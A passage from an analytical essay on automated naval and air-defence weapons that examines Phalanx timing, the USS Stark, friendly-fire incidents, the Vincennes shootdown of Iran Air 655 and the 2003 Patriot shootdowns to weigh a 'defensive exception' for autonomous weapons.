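| 28 km, at the radar horizon | 92 seconds | 31 seconds | Judge this particular object and approve or forbid fire |
| 10 km | 33 seconds | 11 seconds | Confirm a decision that is nearly made |
| 2 km, where the gun can reach it | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | At most press a button, or stop a gun that is already firing |

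These times are generous because they assume that the radar picks out the missile from the waves at once and that somebody is watching. Raising the radar to 30 metres extends the horizon by only about four kilometres, or 14 seconds against the slower missile. The French Exocet flies lower, at about two metres above the sea and just under the speed of sound, according to *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*. At that height it comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away, which leaves about 80 seconds.

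The number of missiles matters more. If six appear together, an officer who considers them one by one has 15 seconds for each if all six are the slower type, or five seconds if they are the faster type, and even that leaves no time to fire.

A captain can therefore choose the gun's mode before any attack, and an officer can judge a particular object as it comes over the horizon. Once the missile is within the gun's range, the crew can do little except let the gun continue. So speed is a good argument for a short automatic phase at the end of an engagement, preferably after people have looked at what is coming. It is a much weaker argument for letting the gun choose its own targets all day.

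### Why the gun seems acceptable

When the target is a missile over open sea, the objections about identification, human dignity and escalation lose most of their force, for the reasons already given. Responsibility is harder to settle. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposed that people keep control if they make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, know enough about the target and the surroundings to judge whether its use is lawful, and have a well-tested weapon and proper training. A captain comes close to that standard if he switches to automatic because missiles are approaching and has checked that no friendly aircraft are near. He knows what is likely to be out there, though not the individual target. But his knowledge goes out of date, and an hour later one of the ship's own helicopters may be returning.

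Horowitz and Scharre also discuss the fear that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets in succession. The Phalanx has a short range and holds only 21 seconds' worth of ammunition, so it can do only limited harm before someone has to reload it.

Being defensive isn't enough to exempt the gun from the objections to autonomous weapons, which return in cases where it is just as defensive. If the incoming object is a crewed aircraft, the gun is protecting the same ship but may kill a pilot, possibly a friendly one. Shooting at such targets is part of the weapon's ordinary purpose. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), a sales brochure, lists aircraft, helicopters and small boats among its targets, along with missiles. The objections also return if the ship is in a busy harbour, where stray rounds could hit a ferry, or if the crew leaves the gun in automatic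 mode for a month, through hundreds of friendly flights.

Conversely, an attack with autonomous weapons can carry little risk. Suppose a navy releases underwater drones for ten minutes to destroy an enemy's uncrewed listening buoys in an empty stretch of ocean. The drones are very unlikely to hurt anyone, and there is little they could mistake for a buoy. The Phalanx is acceptable mostly because of its target, its surroundings and the short time for which it fires by itself.

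Whether a weapon is defensive still matters to some extent. An attacker can usually wait while a person takes another look, but a defender cannot choose when the missile arrives. Shooting down a missile is also less likely to start a war than raiding someone's buoys, because it responds to an attack that has already begun. However, a rule can name the time pressure directly, as the American directive tries to do with "time-critical", and such a rule would not exempt a defensive gun when there were minutes to spare.

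### The Stark and its silent gun

The attack on the American frigate USS Stark shows what can happen when the gun is left off. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocets at the ship in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and thirty-seven sailors died. The first missile failed to explode, but its burning fuel did more damage than the second missile's warhead. According to the investigation that the U.S. Navy (2018) released, the Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack, and the crew fired no weapons.

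The Stark's crew had plenty of warning. Another American ship was regularly reporting the fighter's position, and at about 20:15 the captain told the officer in charge of the Stark's defence to keep a close eye on it. At about 20:50 the sailor who operated the Phalanx left for the toilet without telling that officer. The crew had the fighter on their own radar continuously from about 21:01. Two minutes later, when it was 80 kilometres away, a petty officer asked to send it a standard warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait". At about 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed.

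The first missile was already in flight, at about 21:07, when the officer saw how close the fighter would come and ordered the warnings. A lookout shouted that a missile was inbound, but nobody told the officer, and it struck at about 21:09.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* differs on one point, stating that the crew did not put the gun into standby until about 21:08. By either account, the gun could not have fired by itself when the missiles arrived.

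Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from ahead and to the left, but the gun was at the stern and the ship's superstructure was in the way. The Navy investigators found that the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear shot. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it for practice since 22 March. The Phalanx could have worked only if someone had repaired it, switched it on and turned the ship.

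The Stark case is therefore weaker evidence for the argument from speed than it first appears. The crew had nearly an hour's notice and eight minutes of continuous radar contact, but they were inattentive because they assumed the fighter would fly harmlessly past.

Automation would also help with inattention, but this is a riskier argument for it than the need for speed. Speed is a reason to use automatic mode for a minute or two when missiles are coming, while guarding against inattention means leaving it on through long, quiet watches, when the next fast object to approach is more likely to be a friend. The case for Emil Michael's laser, which would shoot down drones while soldiers sleep, depends partly on the inattention argument.

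### Two guns that hit their own side

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was bombarding Iraqi forces off the coast of Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett two or three miles away. The Missouri's crew released chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

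The accounts differ on when and why it happened. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile, and reports that the Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned". In The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the burst comes later, after the Gloucester had left. The crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, mistook it for smoke from a missile launch and warned the other ships. The Missouri's crew then released chaff, although there was no missile, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff.

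If The War Zone is right, the gun may have had no fault. Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, and the gun fired at something that met its criteria. A technician can repair a faulty gun, but a working gun with criteria that chaff can meet will fire at chaff again until someone changes them.

The directive's limit to materiel targets would not have helped either, because chaff is equipment with nobody aboard, and the people in danger were behind it. The burst was so short that an operator could have done little once the gun began to fire. The crews could have prevented the accident by keeping the ships farther apart or by switching the gun out of automatic mode before anyone released chaff.

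Five years later another Phalanx shot down an allied aircraft, this time after a person had given the order to fire. On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific. The gun hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both men aboard ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them within minutes.

According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the sky was clear and the target was made of material that reflects radar well. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The difference matters because, at the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, the target would have trailed the aircraft by about 23 seconds on the longer cable and by little more than half a second on the shorter one.

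Early reports, including The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), raised the possibility of a mechanical fault. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the Japanese investigation later blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before anyone confirmed where the aircraft was, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake.

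So a human order to fire, in good weather and with no enemy present, did not protect the aircrew. The officer decided when the gun should fire without checking what it would hit. Manufacturers have since added cameras that point along the barrel so that a crew can look at the target first. That should prevent some accidents of this kind, but the crew may not have time to look when a target is in the last two kilometres of its approach.

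The three incidents also bear on responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer after the attack, and both had to leave the service. After the Yugiri accident, Japan held two officers to blame. The Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, and in its account the Defense Department mentions only a malfunction and blames nobody. Critics of autonomous weapons would predict this, but it is only one case, and the Navy had less reason to look for a culprit because the rounds had injured no one.

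### When to switch the gun on

On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used a Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthis had fired from Yemen over the Red Sea. American officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. At 300 metres a second, it would have covered that mile in a little over five seconds. Public accounts don't make clear whether the gun was in automatic mode, but a crew that still had to bring it out of standby would probably have been too late.

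A captain choosing between automatic mode and standby has to compare two risks. Let $p$ be the chance, in a given hour, that the gun stops a missile that would otherwise hit the ship, and $L$ the number of lives this would save. Let $q$ be the chance that it fires at something it shouldn't, and $K$ the number of people this would kill. Automatic mode saves more lives than it costs when

$$pL > qK$$

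The Stark lost 37 sailors, and the Yugiri's gun could have killed two airmen. With those numbers, automatic mode saves more lives than it takes unless mistakes are more than about 18 times as likely as rescues. That ratio is unlikely when an enemy is firing missiles at the ship. On a quiet patrol, with friendly helicopters landing and taking off, the chance of a rescue may be close to zero, and the gun mainly endangers its own side.

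Many people think it is worse to kill an ally than to fail to stop an enemy from killing one of your own crew. On that view, a captain should demand better odds before switching to automatic than counting lives alone would require. But the captain also has a special duty to the people on the ship, who cannot get out of the way.

Manual mode is sometimes a good compromise. The gun tracks the target, and an operator only has to press a button to fire. This adds perhaps a second or two, which is acceptable against a single subsonic missile that somebody has already identified farther out. It is too slow against several missiles at once, or against one that crosses the last two kilometres in two seconds.

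Wrong engagements like those of the Jarrett and the Yugiri appear to have been rare since the Phalanx went to sea in 1980, but this is partly because crews kept the gun in standby, when it can't shoot down a friendly aircraft. Governments therefore can't use the accident record to estimate how often these guns would make mistakes if crews left them in automatic mode for weeks.

The gun's short range also protects bystanders, because airliners seldom fly low within two kilometres of a warship. But warships also carry much longer-range missiles, and in 1988 the crew of an American cruiser used them to shoot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

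## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with missiles fired using Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system. Aegis can engage targets by itself, but the crew fired manually, so this was not an autonomous engagement. The case matters for the defensive exception because the captain sincerely believed he was defending his ship, and the ship's recordings show that he was wrong.

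### What Aegis does

According to CNAS (2021), the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the American forces towards automating air defence. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE turned radar reports from around the United States into tracks, which are records of detected objects, and showed operators which defences could reach each object. The Navy then began work on a smaller version for ships.

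Aegis does the same job with more automation. Its radar follows many aircraft and vessels at once, and its computers number each track and share it with other ships by data link. Senior officers watch large screens showing the tracks on a map. Operators at consoles can select a track and read its course, speed and altitude. To shoot, the crew assigns the track a launcher and a fire-control radar, which lights up the target for the missile in the last part of its flight.

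The crew chooses how much Aegis does without them. They can order every step, or automate some tasks and keep the decision to fire. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) describes the most automated setting, in which Aegis can select and engage targets under conditions the crew has set, without a person triggering each shot.

The Vincennes was somewhere in between. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists the rules the ship's crew had entered into Aegis. The system sent a friend-or-foe (IFF) query to most tracks once a minute. It could alert operators to aircraft approaching within set distances. It would label an unidentified object "assumed enemy" if the object was flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which is faster than sound. One of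 the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with an order to hold fire.

The radar operators had no way to tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do so, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment".

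### The fight with the gunboats

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers since 1987. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack from the air. In April 1988 American and Iranian forces had fought in the same waters, and Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there. Intelligence reports warned of trouble around the Fourth of July weekend. American ships were under a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

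Early on 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and a commander sent the cruiser Vincennes to investigate. At about 06:15 Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran, the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired at them. The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, took his ship and the Montgomery towards the boats at high speed.

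At 06:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire. His superiors wanted to be sure the boats were not leaving, and the Vincennes reported that they were coming closer. Both American ships opened fire at 06:43. Rogers later testified he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him.

Fogarty found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during this fight, which lasted until 07:03. He did not give the minute, so the finding does not establish whether the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired its missiles. The US Department of Defense deleted the sentence containing this finding from an earlier public version of the report. The Navy's rules allowed a captain to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they remained an imminent threat, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. The ship's radio warnings to the airliner described the Vincennes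 as operating in international waters.

### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Its normal route passed over the gunfight. The table compares what happened aboard the Vincennes with the airliner's flight as the ship's tapes recorded it. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time | Aboard the Vincennes | The airliner, from the recordings |
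|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The crew labels the new track "unknown assumed enemy" | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending civilian code 6760 |
| 06:50 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14, and one of the ship's guns jams | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still sending only 6760 |
| 06:51 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away | 29 miles, 7,000 feet |
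| 06:52 | Rogers holds fire as the aircraft passes 20 miles | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | An operator begins to report falling altitude, and Rogers decides to fire | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key | About 12 miles, climbing past 12,300 feet at 380 knots |
| 06:54:43 | The first of two missiles hits | 8 miles, 13,500 feet |

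All 290 people aboard died.

At about 06:51 an officer in the control room jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. But Rogers was also directing a sea battle. After the first gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear, which threw books and equipment off the desks.

The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio. About half the warnings went out on a military frequency and the rest on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency either, because he was climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The crew took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner pilot who had not heard the warnings would also have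 been silent.

The recordings show that people controlled the shot. One operator pressed the button more than 20 times to request a fire-control radar, without effect, because the officer who had to authorise it kept choosing the wrong command. That officer, who had not finished qualifying for his post, pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

### How the crew came to see an F-14

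The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor read IFF signals on a separate instrument, which received signals from one area at a time. When he selected the airliner's track, that area was around the runway at Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The code was 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis itself never recorded that code for Flight 655.

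Crowe found the mistake about altitude "by far the most puzzling". The petty officer responsible for the ship's track information reported that the aircraft was descending, although the display in front of him showed its altitude rising. He repeated the report throughout the last 20 or 30 seconds before the decision, and was shouting by the end.

Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain this. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who expect a particular event may unconsciously reject information that does not fit it and misperceive other information as fitting. The petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would probably dive.

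Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation but hard to test. It can account for almost any misreading after the fact, and the medical team arrived only after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also suggested simpler possibilities. The petty officer may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. The best evidence for scenario fulfilment is that the errors that mattered all made the aircraft seem more dangerous, whereas random errors should sometimes have made it seem less so.

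Several of the crew later misremembered the plane's altitude as about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading from about half a minute after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The Pentagon's first public account contained similar mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had announced that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor at less than 500 miles an hour. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely almost entirely on the crew's testimony.

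The petty officer's mistake reached Rogers because nobody checked it. Rogers relied on a senior air-warfare officer beside him, who could have checked the aircraft's altitude on his own console. General George Crist, who headed the American command responsible for the Gulf, concluded that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. Twenty seconds was too little time to find out whose aircraft it was, but enough to check its altitude. The air-warfare officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

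### The reused track number

Some accounts blame the computers for part of the confusion. When the Vincennes first detected the airliner, Aegis numbered it 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two reports and kept 4131. Within minutes, 4474 was the number of a military aircraft far to the south-east.

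The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* treats this as decisive. In its account, Rogers asked about 4474, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but 4474 was an American jet.

Fogarty's report offers some support for this. During 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes selected the new 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the recordings show the airliner at no more than about 385 knots.

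But in Fogarty's opinion no mix-up of tracks had occurred, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That rules out a computer error, but a person could still have used the old number. The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Rogers received correct altitude reports until about then, and the false ones came afterwards. The petty officer also remembered noticing the number change while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

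Investigators could not settle the question from the tapes because they could not recover what Rogers and his senior officers had selected on their own consoles. The old track number may have added to the confusion about speed, but it does not explain the petty officer's reports well, since he was watching the right track and called out the wrong altitude.

### A different judgement aboard the Sides

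David Carlson, captain of the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from a ship without Aegis. He told investigators that he had judged it no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, he detected no fighter radar, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. He saw it at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he thought the track "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

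Carlson had the easier task because the aircraft was not flying at his ship and he did not have to decide whether to shoot. Some of his crew recalled recognising an airliner, but by the time they testified everybody knew that it had been one. Still, they had read the altitude, the most important number, correctly with less advanced equipment. The altitudes they remembered fit the recordings far better than those remembered aboard the Vincennes.

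According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Carlson then kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own. The Vincennes did have excellent data, but the people advising Rogers were not using it.

### What the Navy changed

The senior officers could not see an aircraft's altitude on the large screens on 3 July, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying it there. He also wanted the IFF instrument to follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected, and crews to practise with simulated attacks in which airliners were also present. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, approved the recommendations with his commanders' amendments.

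By early August the task force in the Gulf had revised its radio warnings, and Crist had promised to correct the instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules for opening fire as they were.

The investigators found no negligence, and nobody lost a command over the shootdown on their recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer drew criticism for failing to verify what he told Rogers, but Carlucci withdrew the censure Crist had given him.

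This complicates the objection that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. A human crew made this decision, and still effectively nobody was held responsible, because the officers had acted on reports from people they had good reason to trust. But investigators could at least question Rogers, compare his reasons with the tapes and decide whether to blame him. They chose not to blame him, though that decision is open to dispute. If Aegis had fired automatically, they would instead have had to ask who had approved its settings, and whether that person could have foreseen an airliner flying over a gunfight.

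### Would Aegis have spared the airliner?

Fogarty gave supporters of automation their best argument when he wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information from his computers. The computers showed the aircraft climbing steadily in an airway, at an ordinary speed for an airliner, and sending a civilian code. Crist thought the false report that it was diving might have been pivotal. Unlike the crew, Aegis could not be influenced by fear during the gunfight or by memories of the Stark.

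Crowe disagreed. He argued that correct information would probably not have changed the outcome, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. A real attacker could send a civilian code, and the Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no code. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still descend and attack.

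An automatic system would have had the correct data, but its decision would have depended on the rules somebody had entered. If the crew had set Aegis to shoot at any "assumed enemy" that came within 12 miles and did not answer warnings, it would have shot down Flight 655, which met all of those criteria, and an officer would have had less opportunity to suggest that it was an airliner. If the rule had also required a dive or a military code, Aegis would not have fired on Flight 655, but it also would not have fired on a fighter that imitated an airliner until the last moment, which was the attack Crowe feared.

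So the recordings support the narrower claim that computers can correct people about facts the radar measures. If a crew member reports a descent while the altitude is rising, a warning on the captain's screen would be valuable. The recordings don't show that a computer could have worked out who was flying the aircraft or what the pilot intended.

Critics of automation argue that the machine influences the decision long before anyone fires. Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that automation has left their operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators mostly supervise, but in a crisis they have only seconds to judge a situation that the system has already sorted and labelled for them.

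The case only partly fits the usual worry about automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it. On altitude, the Vincennes's crew believed a colleague over the computer. But Aegis did affect what people believed in other ways. Once an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen, every senior officer could see a guess based on one stray signal. The admiral at headquarters, who could not check this guess, approved the shot partly because of his confidence in Aegis. Carlson stayed silent for a similar reason.

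Aegis also let Rogers shoot at an aircraft that he could not see. Fogarty observed that American naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". A Phalanx crew only has to judge what comes within two kilometres, but Rogers had to judge an aircraft more than 20 kilometres away because, if it was an F-14, waiting would have brought him within range of its missiles. A defensive weapon with a longer range covers more innocent traffic, and its crew has to guess earlier whether an aircraft is hostile.

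### Whether the shot was defensive

In a statement on the day of the incident, President Ronald Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Whether he was right depends on what "defensive" describes.

If "defensive" describes the war, it is unclear whether the United States was acting defensively. It was not a party to the war between Iran and Iraq, and it presented its escorts as protection for neutral shipping. Iran considered the escorts a provocation because they hindered its retaliation for Iraqi attacks. It is about as unclear whether the mission was defensive. The Vincennes had gone to investigate a threat to merchant ships, but when the airliner took off, the ship was fighting boats it had chased towards the Iranian coast. Rogers, its captain, could argue that the boats had fired first and then turned towards him.

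The missiles were defensive in position because they were guarding the ship that carried them. But that ship had moved into the fight and, at some point, into another country's waters, so the missiles' position alone is little evidence of who created the danger. The missiles were also defensive by design, since they were built to shoot down aircraft, although the cruiser was firing its guns at boats at the same time.

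We can say clearly whether the shooting was defensive only if we judge it by its target, and by that test it was not. The people on Flight 655 were attacking nobody. Rogers's belief that they were may excuse him, just as a court might excuse a householder who shoots a stranger after mistaking a torch for a gun, but it does not make the passengers and crew attackers.

A defensive exception has to account for mistakes like the shooting down of Flight 655. If it covers any shot that the crew reasonably believes to be defensive, it covers this one, and airline passengers' safety depends on how well crews identify aircraft. If it covers only shots at real attackers, crews cannot be certain when they fire that they are complying with it. The first version is even harder to apply to an automatic weapon, because a machine has no beliefs for a court to examine, and the court could only ask whether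 people chose sensible criteria for the weapon.

The American directive avoids the dilemma by classifying weapons by their intended use instead of assessing each shot. This works for deciding which weapons need a senior review, but it would not have protected Flight 655.

Criteria based on how the target flies would have done more to protect the airliner. The Vincennes's crew had entered a rule for very fast objects, which could not have labelled the airliner an enemy because no Airbus can fly at 1,150 knots. That rule alone would miss slower missiles like the Exocets that hit the Stark, but Exocets skim the waves, far lower than an airliner flies 20 kilometres from a runway. A crew could let Aegis fire automatically at objects that are either extremely fast or extremely low, and leave decisions about everything else to people. Such a rule would protect passengers by limiting what the weapon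 can shoot at, and it would work equally well whether the ship was guarding a convoy or covering an invasion.

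## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A weapon that fires only at objects that fly like missiles is safe for aircraft as long as its computers can tell the two apart. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries worked under roughly that restriction, with orders to defend against missiles but not aircraft. They still destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen, because their computers showed missiles where there were none. The Patriot crews trusted this incorrect data, which was a different error from that of the Vincennes crew, who had overlooked correct data about Flight 655.

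### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has missile launchers, a radar and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the computers use radar readings to calculate each object's altitude, speed and path. They then distinguish aircraft from missiles and identify the type of missile. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew sees the result as a symbol on the screen.

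The crews in Iraq were looking for two kinds of missile. A tactical ballistic missile is a fairly short-range rocket that climbs and then falls on its target, as Iraq's Scuds did in 1991. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so a Patriot battery is a natural target for it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computers help prepare an engagement, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The crew's job is to watch the screen, question doubtful tracks and step in if something looks wrong. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, but in automatic mode the crew has few opportunities to influence an engagement short of halting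 it.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic logic was too "brittle" for this environment, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

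That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because a falling Scud left too little time for people to control each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode, though it had reasons for doubt. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriots had destroyed no more than four of 47 Scuds. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriots had also fired at phantom targets, and an Army official admitted in 1992 that stray electronic signals from American equipment were involved.

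### The British Tornado

On the third day of the 2003 war, a Patriot battery fired at a target that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a battle log in which the battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and launched a missile before the soldiers supervising it had time to use their override.

About 12 hours later, at 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly.

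*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) presents the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

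The computers identified hostile missiles partly by how an object flew and partly by whether it failed to answer an IFF query. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two IFF modes might have saved the Tornado. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board considered this a contributing cause, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's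 transponder could still reply in Mode 1.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself, and by the board's account the crew launched the missile.

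Accounts of how long the crew had to decide vary widely. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the misclassification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may refer to different intervals.

On any of these figures, the crew faced a deadline only because the computers had mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which would have hit the battery if they had waited. The Tornado would have flown on and landed. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computers would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The argument from speed assumes that the emergency is real, but here the computers' mistake created it.

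American investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it, but no Americans were hurt, the Associated Press reported. It was an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other Patriot crew had thought they were shooting at the night before.

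Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi system and "did the right thing". The newspaper's article, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, reported that the pilot had averted disaster by firing first, though it is not certain that the battery was about to shoot. Either way, the pilot was protecting himself when he attacked a weapon that was there to protect soldiers.

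There is only weak evidence that nobody was at the battery's screens, which would make this an extreme case of unsupervised defence. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) states that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. But the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, as saying that when the F-16's missile struck, "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack." StrategyPage's account could be a garbled version of that moment.

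The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, writes that several other pilots had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the radar planes for help in getting a Patriot to break its lock.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

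Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a bombing raid near Karbala, in central Iraq. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reconstructed what happened on the ground from Army sources. Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that seemed to have been launched from Iraq and to be heading for the battery. Battalion headquarters had the same track. Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer there ordered Echo to bring up its launchers.

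Hawley gives the order as "Bring your launchers to ready." In his account, the officer only wanted the battery to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Riggs's sources told him that the soldiers could have opened a page of data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

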